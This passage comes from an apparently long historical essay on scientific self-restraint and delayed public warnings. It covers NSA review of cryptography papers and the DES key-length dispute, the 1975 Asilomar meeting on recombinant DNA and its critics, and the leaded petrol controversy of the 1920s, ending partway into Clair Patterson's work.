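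The small number of objections is good evidence that the NSA did not use the review to shut the field down. It is weaker evidence about the dangers in the field, because authors who distrusted the agency could choose not to submit their papers. However, the field produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so the 46 submitted for review were a substantial share of the work. The agency still worried that journals were considering papers before it had finished checking them, and that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through.

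The sources also disagree on how the scheme ended. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect. Inman recalled that people used it for about a decade, until cryptography had so many uses that the procedure broke down. Both may be right if the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had forgotten it. Davida's compulsory system was never introduced. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that voluntary review was the best approach anyone had been able to devise. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and one agency with the skill to judge their papers.

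### The short key and the secret attack

A separate dispute over an encryption standard had made researchers suspicious of the NSA before Meyer wrote his letter. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for an encryption method that the government could use for unclassified data and businesses could adopt. The NSA helped to evaluate the best submission, a design from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

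Hellman and Diffie's main complaint was about the length of the key. A key of 56 binary digits, or bits, has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and an attacker who tries them all will find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the work. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a special machine would take 2 to 10 years and $10 million to $12 million to build, and then six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. At that speed, trying every 48-bit key would take less than six minutes, and trying every 64-bit key would take more than eight months.

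Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the Data Encryption Standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. In his 1979 speech, Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs considers this misleading, if not incorrect. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already reported that the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, although it also found that IBM had made all the decisions and that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Inman later said that the aim had been to protect people and companies against competitors, but not against a country with a dedicated effort to break the codes. Bank customers might have accepted that level of protection, but nobody openly told them about the limit.

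Johnson also records reasoning inside the NSA that a single influential standard might "drive out competitors" and leave the agency with fewer systems to worry about. This is rare documentary evidence of an incumbent weighing how a safety standard would narrow the market, even though the NSA sold nothing. Some of its staff took the opposing view that securing American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones.

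The critics' suspicion of a trapdoor, a hidden flaw that only the NSA could use, was less well founded. IBM had declined to reveal all its design criteria, explaining that the NSA had asked it to keep quiet about sensitive information produced by the agency's tests. Years later the National Research Council wrote that some of the changes the NSA suggested appeared to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was not widely known in the 1970s. The attack compares how pairs of slightly different messages come out after encryption. It was very probably at least part of what IBM had agreed not to discuss.

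There was good reason for the silence. Publishing the attack would have taught other governments how to break weaker ciphers, while DES users were safe from it without knowing that it existed. Later arrangements for repairing software flaws before announcing them were similar. But secrecy also made an honest precaution look like sabotage. Outsiders could count the bits in the key and argue about the cost of a key-search machine, but they could not check the secret design criteria, and those who suspected that the criteria hid a weakness were wrong.

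The best evidence against a trapdoor is what Boak told his own colleagues in secret in 1981. He said the NSA still saw no way to solve DES except by trying every key, and that its director had endorsed DES for some classified traffic. When asked whether the agency could break it, he would say only "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you". Most of the scientists the senators consulted had thought DES would be adequate for five to ten years, but the government renewed it as late as 1993.

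### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

The dispute over cryptography was one of several in which officials tried to keep unclassified research from foreigners. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported on such efforts. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel concluded that policies of "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. It recommended limits on the use of research contracts to control scientific information.

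In April 1982 President Reagan had signed an order that required researchers on government grants to protect any results they believed required classification. In September 1985 he adopted a policy closer to the panel's, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Federally funded fundamental research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security required control, officials were to use classification. This put the burden on officials to classify a result instead of informally pressing its author. But the directive did not change existing statutory restrictions, so it did not settle the export question that Meyer had raised. In 1996 most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed a munitions export licence, and the NSA still advised on those licences. The agency came to support looser export rules only in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's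 Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

### What Inman and Hellman said later

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that his fears had been largely mistaken. Foreign governments adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was less dramatic. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. At first he had been puzzled that academics cared about encryption, because the only buyers he knew of outside governments were drug dealers. After foreign spies stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he worried about weak security in private companies as much as Hellman had in the 1970s. He said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

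Inman's change of mind is stronger evidence than a critic's verdict would be, but he had the benefit of hindsight, and demand might have grown if the NSA had not discouraged it. Hellman, who won the argument, was harder on himself. He remembered thinking during the dispute, "Forget about what's right. Go with this, you've got a tiger by the tail." He saw the danger in this when he watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which the atomic scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He concluded that they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and that he had done the same. He still thought he would have done most of what he did, but he knew he had not made his decision by weighing Inman's case.

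## Choosing the participants and the questions: the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, 1975

Unlike the cryptographers, whom the NSA asked for restraint, molecular biologists called for it themselves. In July 1974 some of the most eminent people in the field published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume them. The scientists threatened nobody and kept no results secret, but a handful of them had chosen the participants and the questions, and the meeting's conclusions became the basis of American rules on genetic engineering.

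### From Janet Mertz's experiment to the 1974 pause

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting up DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, so fragments from unrelated species will stick together. Another enzyme seals the joint. To copy a spliced gene, a biologist attaches it to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that replicates inside a bacterium, and lets the bacterium multiply. One cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can become a hundred billion in a day, according to Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). If the gene works in its new host, those cells may all make its product, such as human insulin.

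In 1971 Mertz had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer among people, and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was angry at first, but after talking to friends and colleagues he could not convince himself there was no risk. He doubted that he had the right to accept a risk on behalf of the people who worked around him, and he stopped the experiment that December.

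Mertz had a wider worry. As an undergraduate she had taken a course with Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who taught students about the possible eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that she later said society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit. Students at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 made a similar argument to Berg, debating until midnight whether anyone should do such work at all. The writer John Lear reported that Berg would rather have discussed health hazards but had no chance to speak. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes this account but finds factual errors in nearby passages of Lear's, so it may not be exact.

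In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and copied the result in *E. coli*. Their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned the National Academy of Sciences in a letter that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed the letter that September, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

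According to *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020), the committee's members agreed in April 1974 to keep decisions within the scientific community as far as possible. In their letter of July 1974, they asked researchers to postpone experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already have, and experiments that would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids. They also urged caution in splicing other animal DNA, since much of it might contain sequences found in tumour viruses. The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting to assess the risks. The meeting would be an occasion to reconsider the pause, whereas Gregory Breit had planned no such review when he asked physicists to withhold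 their papers in 1940.

Everyone kept to the pause, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of what people worried about AI might learn from the case. The pause lasted about seven months, though Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at Asilomar, remembered it as two years.

### Who came to Asilomar

The organisers were Berg, Singer, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, counted six. The sixth was probably Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist who was supposed to join the committee but took no part, for reasons Cobb could not establish. The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting.

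Dworkin counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists, 16 reporters and four lawyers, not including the organisers. Nobody at the meeting came from the developing world. The reporters worked for outlets as different as the *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*, so the organisers were not hiding the meeting. Three of the lawyers were law professors. The fourth, Daniel Singer, was an officer of a bioethics institute and the husband of one of the organisers.

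The scientists who most strongly opposed the research were also missing. Many belonged to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists that formed around the protests of the 1960s. Dworkin says the organisers invited their opponents, who stayed away. But Yi reports that when one of the planners asked Signer about the risks of mixing bacterial and animal genes, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and he was not invited. Both accounts may be true, since the organisers could have invited critics who wanted to discuss laboratory hazards but not one who wanted to discuss something else.

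Science for the People sent an open letter instead of attending, calling for the public to be directly involved. The organisers circulated it, but the participants did not discuss it. Dworkin thought the critics were sensible to stay away, because the other scientists would have outvoted them or drawn them into a compromise, and either way their presence would have made the result look more legitimate. Their absence also makes the near-unanimity at Asilomar poor evidence of agreement among biologists in general.

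### The agenda and the vote

Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. He thought the ethics and politics of altering humans would get in the way of a technical discussion of biological hazards. Biological weapons were a current issue. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, came into force a month later. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, was not there to raise the matter. The deliberate misuse of biology became a central issue decades later, in disputes over research on dangerous pathogens.

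For three days the participants showed slides and asked one another technical questions. When anyone asked about policy, the people running the sessions ignored the question or put it off until Wednesday night. According to Dworkin, the one policy point speakers did make, over and over, was that it was crucial to avoid outside control.

On Wednesday night three of the lawyers had twenty minutes each. Alexander Capron described how government could regulate the research, and criticised the scientists for not facing the policy questions they had come to settle. Dworkin told them that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Lawyers would have found this elementary, he wrote, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep others from regulating them. According to Huzair, the lawyers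 also warned that federal agencies would take the lead if the participants failed to agree on a system of self-regulation.

The organisers spent most of that night finishing a statement, and several of them told Dworkin that the legal session had strongly affected it. Participants received the text, about 2,500 words long, at half past eight on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. They voted on the provisions one by one. When people asked for an amendment to be repeated or discussed further, they were told that time was short and that the wording did not have to be perfect, because this was not a legal document. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting. The statement passed by a large majority, and the organisers polished it for the NIH only after the vote. Grace reports that Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson voted against it.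 Watson had signed the 1974 letter but had since changed his mind.

The scientists seem to have been more cautious because they wanted to keep control of their research. They knew that Congress and the press were watching, and lax rules would have invited the regulation they feared. As long as the threat of regulation lasted, their self-interest favored safety.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

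The meeting's main idea was to lift the pause but demand stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms had ranked the experiments in advance. The system eventually had four levels of physical containment, which the NIH labelled P1 to P4. They ranged from little more than good laboratory practice to a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Three levels of biological containment added another barrier by using weakened bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Cloning the human insulin gene required P4. Some experiments, including certain ones with plasmids, were off limits for the time being.

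Nobody had measured these risks. Many scientists suspected that animal DNA contained dormant cancer viruses, so they ranked work with it among the most dangerous. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, complained that virologists had dominated the discussions and that the harshest prohibitions fell on people who studied bacteria. Even among the invited experts, the ranking may have depended on whose worries prevailed. Others thought the danger was slight. Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the new hybrids. Grace concludes that the assessments rested on intuition and speculation, and often called for expertise in fields such as epidemiology that the participants probably lacked.

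There was better evidence that laboratories were careless. Around January 1973 Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed, though nobody fell ill. That month a smaller meeting at Asilomar discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale suggested there that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. Berg argued for caution, partly on behalf of less expert people who relied on scientists' judgment for their safety. Both men were weighing risks to people who were not at the meeting, such as technicians and cleaners.

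According to Cassata and de Chadarevian's *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), the European Molecular Biology Organization also helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. In Britain, where trade unions helped make policy on the research alongside government and industry, Huzair found that laboratory safety and workers' rights were central.

### Stanford's patent application

The meeting's organisers left out commerce too, although some of them knew it was already involved. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read a newspaper article about using bacteria to make useful substances. He persuaded Cohen to help the university seek a patent. Cohen filed a description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the letter asking others to wait. In November, during the pause, Stanford applied for the patent in his and Boyer's names.

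The timing has an innocent explanation, since the legal deadline for an application was near and the experiments had taken place before the pause. Cohen said that any income should go to the university and that he would not profit personally. But he did not tell the meeting about the application. In January 1975 John Morrow, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria, wrote to Berg about the patent. He told Cohen and Boyer that it must not restrict other scientists' research. On 10 February Reimers reported that Stanford biochemists were uneasy about how seeking a patent would look while telling everyone else to "go slow".

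Yi, citing Cobb, writes that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. That fear was reasonable, but it also meant that most participants debated the rules without knowing that Stanford was seeking rights over the techniques. When his co-author Robert Helling asked him about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. Some people had evidently heard rumours, because *Rolling Stone* described a man hiding behind his hat like a newly arrested mobster, and Cohen later admitted that he was the man.

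When critics attacked the patent in 1976, Cohen replied that it would help safety, because Stanford could require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. The guidelines covered only work that the NIH funded, so this requirement would have filled a real gap. But even academics did not always follow them. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF who was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach and went on studying the clones for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among its competitive young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

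Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976. To avoid needing a P4 laboratory, its scientists built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which put the work outside the guidelines. They had bacteria producing insulin by September 1978, while Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to take his rival project to a P4 laboratory in Britain. Yi argues that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently. So the rules probably helped Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, though nobody could have planned this when writing it. The restraint had also set back Berg, its leading advocate. While his group kept tumour virus genes out of bacteria, Cohen and Boyer moved ahead with plasmids, and Berg was upset to find that his own student, Morrow, had helped them.

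### The Cambridge board and the failed federal bills

The NIH finished its guidelines in the summer of 1976. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, complained that the committee that wrote them consisted mostly of scientists who used the techniques or planned to. Committee member Sidney Udenfriend, director of the Roche Institute for Molecular Biology, feared that if non-scientists could question this work, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". His remark is unusually plain evidence that at least one of the people writing the rules wanted to protect scientists' authority over more than recombinant DNA.

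At that time Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City councillor Barbara Ackerman already knew of the plan when she went to a low-key university meeting about it, and a local newspaper made it public at about the same time. Mayor Alfred Vellucci took up the cause, and hundreds of people came to council meetings to hear scientists argue for and against the research. The council halted P3 and P4 work in the city for six months while a board of residents examined the risks. The city manager chose board members with no personal or professional interest in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, a homemaker, an engineer and two physicians.

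The board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. It allowed the research, but on stricter terms than the NIH's. Laboratories had to check whether organisms were escaping, and the city was to have its own biohazards committee. The board also asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers. The register would let doctors look for illnesses that take years to appear, whereas the NIH had concentrated on short-term dangers. The board wrote that such decisions must not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The city put the board's recommendations into law, and a proposal to ban P3 and P4 work indefinitely failed by a narrow margin.

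According to Park and Thacher, the board showed that people without scientific training could judge between experts, but it needed help from dissenting scientists, and Cambridge had unusually many of them. The council had asked the board to consider only health and safety, so the board did not examine who would profit from the research or what people might use it for, though it called for a wider debate on such questions. LeMoult (2026) reports in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* that the hearings are now the subject of a play and that many regard them as a model of public participation in science.

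Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "and they were making it in private". Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none passed. Cohen was among the scientists who worked against legislation. The NIH began loosening its guidelines in late 1978.

The loosening has two explanations. Biologists had discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA, called introns, that bacteria cannot process, which made it less likely that a stray animal gene would do anything in *E. coli*. This new evidence was a good reason to relax the rules. The historian Susan Wright, whose work Huzair summarises, stresses that scientists, with industry's support, pushed for looser rules once it was clear they could block Congress. The two developments came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

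Local rules did not do the damage that scientists had feared. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) studies the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. He argues that local regulation enabled the industry to operate, and that communities there asked broader questions than the scientists had in 1975. Boston also had Harvard, MIT and plenty of money, so its success does not prove that the rules caused the growth, but it is evidence against the claim that letting outsiders take part would have ruined the research.

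### What the critics say the meeting left out

Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board and later wrote a history of the controversy, criticised the meeting for treating the issue as technical. Wright argued that the meeting effectively silenced dissenters and reduced their concerns to a question of containment. In her view, public participation before 1976 was largely an illusion.

In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut argue that scientists who regulate themselves begin by narrowing the question to the risks they know best. The remaining questions are technical, so other people must defer to the scientists, who take broader objections as a sign that the public does not understand. At Asilomar the participants asked how to keep organisms inside the laboratory. They did not consider releasing organisms on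 purpose, because they felt unable to assess it reliably, and they did not discuss who would own the results.

Jasanoff and her colleagues see the later conflicts over genetically modified crops as the return of these questions. American activists had to sue before officials complied with existing law on matters such as environmental impact statements. Abroad, there were consumer boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization. But a few more hours of discussion in 1975 would probably not have prevented quarrels over crops that nobody had yet made. Their account of how the meeting's reputation was later used is more persuasive. In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and others called for a moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome, and the National Academies planned a summit of experts with Asilomar as a precedent, even though the 1975 meeting had refused to discuss human genetic engineering.

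### Whether the good outcome answers the critics

Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the meeting had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". He had good evidence. Researchers observed the pause, and the guidelines became looser as knowledge grew, until by 2015 they placed few constraints on the work. There is no known case of the harm that people feared. According to Grace, Berg also regarded the spread of better laboratory safety practices as one of Asilomar's most important results. Those practices would have been worth having even if recombinant DNA was harmless.

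Dworkin, who had found the procedure "nearly beyond belief", also defended the organisers. They had stopped their own work, alerted the public and risked their colleagues' anger. In 1978 he found it hard to believe that any of them was better off than if they had kept quiet. He thought it unfair to blame them for considering their own interests along with other people's. But he was troubled that scientists who set rules for scientists would always face a charge of self-interest that they could not disprove, even when it was false.

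The safe outcome is weaker evidence for the procedure than Berg suggested. If the hybrids were never very dangerous, a careless meeting would have ended just as well. If they were dangerous, containment may have prevented a disaster, but then the breach at UCSF should worry us. A small rise in cancer among laboratory workers decades later would also be hard to notice without records like the register the Cambridge board wanted.

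Much of the criticism was about who had the right to decide, and a good safety record cannot settle that. Nor does it settle whether scientists should have discussed the patent, or whether the public should have had a say before the pause ended. Dworkin wrote that by the time of the meeting, nobody there even considered giving up the research. Outsiders might well have allowed the research too, as the Cambridge board did after hearing the critics.

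Baltimore's exclusions also had some merit. Molecular biologists had no special competence in eugenics or arms control, and few of their critics would have welcomed their rulings on either. In Grace's study, Baltimore maintains that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones, which suggests that leaving weapons out did little harm, though he is judging his own decision. He could still have recommended that others consider the excluded subjects before the research went ahead. In Cambridge, the city council, which had not been at Asilomar, had to make that happen.

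## Asking for proof before warning the public: leaded petrol and tobacco

The biologists who met at Asilomar had put off their own experiments until they could agree on rules. Leaded petrol companies in the 1920s and cigarette companies in the 1950s instead wanted doctors, health officials and reporters to hold back their warnings until somebody had proved that the product did harm. Unlike a request to withhold dangerous knowledge, a request to delay warnings leaves the product on sale while everyone waits. In both industries, the companies also paid for much of the research that might have supplied the proof.

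### The deaths of 1924

Early car engines wasted most of their fuel. Compressing the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark made them more efficient, but the fuel then burned too fast and the engine knocked. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a few cubic centimetres of the liquid tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon owned a company for the additive, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, and the chemical firm DuPont helped to make the additive.

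Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and built up in the body. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would linger near the ground on busy streets. The head of the division that would have tested this objected that the work might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who ran the Service, wrote to DuPont's chairman, and Midgley replied. He admitted that nobody had done experiments but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

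General Motors realised that people would distrust its own study, so in 1923 it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to test exhaust fumes. It asked the Bureau not to issue progress reports because newspapers were "apt to give scare headlines". Bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters in case one leaked. By June 1924 the Bureau had to show its manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed.

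The company did not have to stay silent. In July 1924, months before the Bureau published anything, a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died and 35 others fell severely ill at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, where 49 people worked with tetraethyl lead. Some hallucinated and became violent. The *New York Times* quoted a company doctor as suggesting that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". The day after the last death, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, which largely cleared exhaust fumes from leaded petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and other places had already begun to ban the fuel.

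Reporters then found deaths at other plants. Workers at DuPont's factory in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects. A local editor told the *Times* that DuPont suppressed such news. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe. Rosner and Markowitz point out that he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

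### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. He had no power to ban leaded petrol or to pay the scientists' railway fares. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the most outspoken critic, asked that the conference finish in a day because he and his colleagues were paying their own expenses. The companies had stopped selling leaded petrol about two weeks earlier, so the dispute was about whether sales would resume and who would decide.

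Frank Howard, speaking for the companies in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that might let a gallon of petrol go 50 or even 100 per cent further. This was a serious benefit, because Americans feared that oil would run short. A naval officer added that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory aircraft fuel he had. Howard thought it would be an unheard-of blunder to abandon such a product out of fear, and argued that if its development had to stop, it should be because of proof.

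Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale. Carbon monoxide and lead leave an engine through the same pipe, and he had already measured carbon monoxide in streets and garages. From the ratio of lead to carbon monoxide, he calculated that a person on a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and a garage worker several times as much. One authority had estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson granted that the real figures would be lower if some lead stayed in the exhaust system.

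Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, told the conference she saw no way to supervise drivers and garage hands as if they were factory staff. She knew of no trade using lead that was entirely safe, even in factories with doctors and conscientious owners, and she asked the chemists to find a substitute. She recalled that British chemists had replaced a poisonous solvent used on fighter planes during the war after about a dozen deaths. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, had told the same conference that alcohols and certain other compounds also allowed high compression without knocking, though he said that most of the fuel supply did not behave this way. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses executives of falsely claiming there was no alternative.

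Other speakers disagreed about what the absence of known victims meant. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, had written to thirteen cities and received eleven replies, none of which reported illness from leaded petrol. He argued that more than two years of sales should have produced some cases. Henderson replied that not one doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. He had found that ordinary physicians in Danbury, Connecticut, missed mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

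The people at the conference did not know that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl. According to Rosner and Markowitz, he had passed a labour group's private criticisms to the government scientist in charge of the exhaust study. He had also written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that endorsed the fuel's "complete safety". In private he agreed with a colleague that lead was an undesirable hazard, but he feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the fuel for Ethyl, wrote confidentially that he was convinced there was some hazard. People whose work an industry funds may keep such doubts private, a problem that now also applies to staff at AI companies.

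New York State's health commissioner proposed that Cumming appoint a committee to report by 1 January, and that sales stop until then. The argument was over stopping sales. Howard was inclined to agree that it was wise, but said the companies "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". An Ethyl colleague complained that they would be "forced to do something which we would voluntarily do". The delegates gave way and unanimously endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily. Sales remained suspended, but the company had avoided setting a precedent that a public meeting could stop them.

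### The seven-month study

Cumming's committee of seven included David Edsall, a Harvard dean who had told the conference that only long and careful study could measure the hazard. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared 77 drivers and 57 garage and filling-station workers who used leaded petrol with 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used unleaded petrol, and with 61 men in factories where lead dust was a known problem. Some of the drivers using leaded petrol had two years' exposure. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

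The comparison could detect obvious poisoning in working men within a couple of years, but not the effects of decades of exposure. It included no children, who later proved to be the most vulnerable. The 36 drivers counted as unexposed worked for the city of Dayton, where leaded petrol had first gone on sale, so some of them had probably breathed exhaust from cars using it.

The committee acknowledged these weaknesses. It had observed slight storage of lead in the body and warned that this might eventually cause disease in susceptible people, and that conditions could change if the fuel became widespread. It urged Congress to pay for further study under the Surgeon General. C.-E. A. Winslow, one of its members, wanted the report to state that the limited time had ruled out a more extensive study.

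Congress never paid for the follow-up studies. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked for Ethyl, wrote in 1928 that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should continue the research at its own expense, supervised by the Public Health Service. Ethyl and scientists it employed carried out the later studies. The committee had warned that its evidence covered only a short period, but in practice its findings served as permission to sell leaded petrol indefinitely.

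### Kehoe's rule and his laboratory

At the conference, Kehoe had promised that if anyone showed "an actual hazard", Ethyl would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material because of opinions. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) credits the historian Alan Loeb with naming this the Kehoe rule. Under it, lead stayed in petrol until critics could demonstrate harm.

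Kehoe never specified what would count as showing a hazard, and a company could find some uncertainty in any study, even though his rule sounds like ordinary scientific caution. Ethyl would profit whether or not the fuel was harmful, at least until someone proved harm, and the public would bear any damage in the meantime. Joseph Aub of Harvard had proposed the opposite rule at the conference. He calculated that if all American petrol contained lead, cars would spread 50,000 tons of it across the country each year, and he thought somebody must first prove this was safe. By the early 1970s, according to Nriagu, cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons a year.

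Critics could rarely produce the proof because Kehoe's side did most of the research. General Motors had hired him in 1924, and he became Ethyl's medical director as well as head of the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject" and that its conclusions shaped the views of health officials in America and abroad.

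A funder in this position need not falsify anything, because it can decide which questions researchers ask, which people they examine and for how long. Henderson told the conference that in 1922 the companies had asked him and others to investigate leaded petrol, but dropped the idea when the scientists insisted on doing so freely. Kehoe mainly studied lead's effects on men at work, and researchers who depended on the same money had little reason to study babies first.

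### Why Kehoe's comparison groups hid the problem

To show that leaded petrol adds lead to people's bodies, a researcher needs a comparison group without that exposure. In his first animal experiment, Kehoe dripped leaded petrol on some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but when he killed and analysed them, both groups contained about the same amount of lead. He told the conference that someone had stored returned cans of the concentrated additive in the same room, and that its dust had probably contaminated the animals and their food.

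Kehoe's human comparison group had a similar problem. He recruited men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, because leaded petrol had never been sold there, and asked them about earlier work with lead. To his surprise, the laboratory found lead in the urine or faeces of all ten men whose results were ready. Edsall thought there must have been a technical error. Aub said that normal people excreted no lead. Howard Haggard of Yale inferred that the lead came from exhaust, although Kehoe had chosen Columbus to rule this out.

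Kehoe was probably right that ordinary Americans carried lead, which some critics had called impossible, because Americans were already exposed to it from sources such as paint and pipes. His mistake was to treat a common level as natural and therefore harmless. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a human body free of industrial pollution holds one unit of lead, an ordinary city resident's body 100 and a garage worker's 130. A study comparing the resident with the worker would find a modest increase of 30 per cent. If neither man looked ill, 100 would seem normal and 130 tolerable. The study would not show that both men carried at least 100 times as much lead as an unpolluted body.

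### Clair Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson came to the study of lead from geochemistry rather than medicine. He worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and had used traces of lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth. To do this he had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it almost everywhere.

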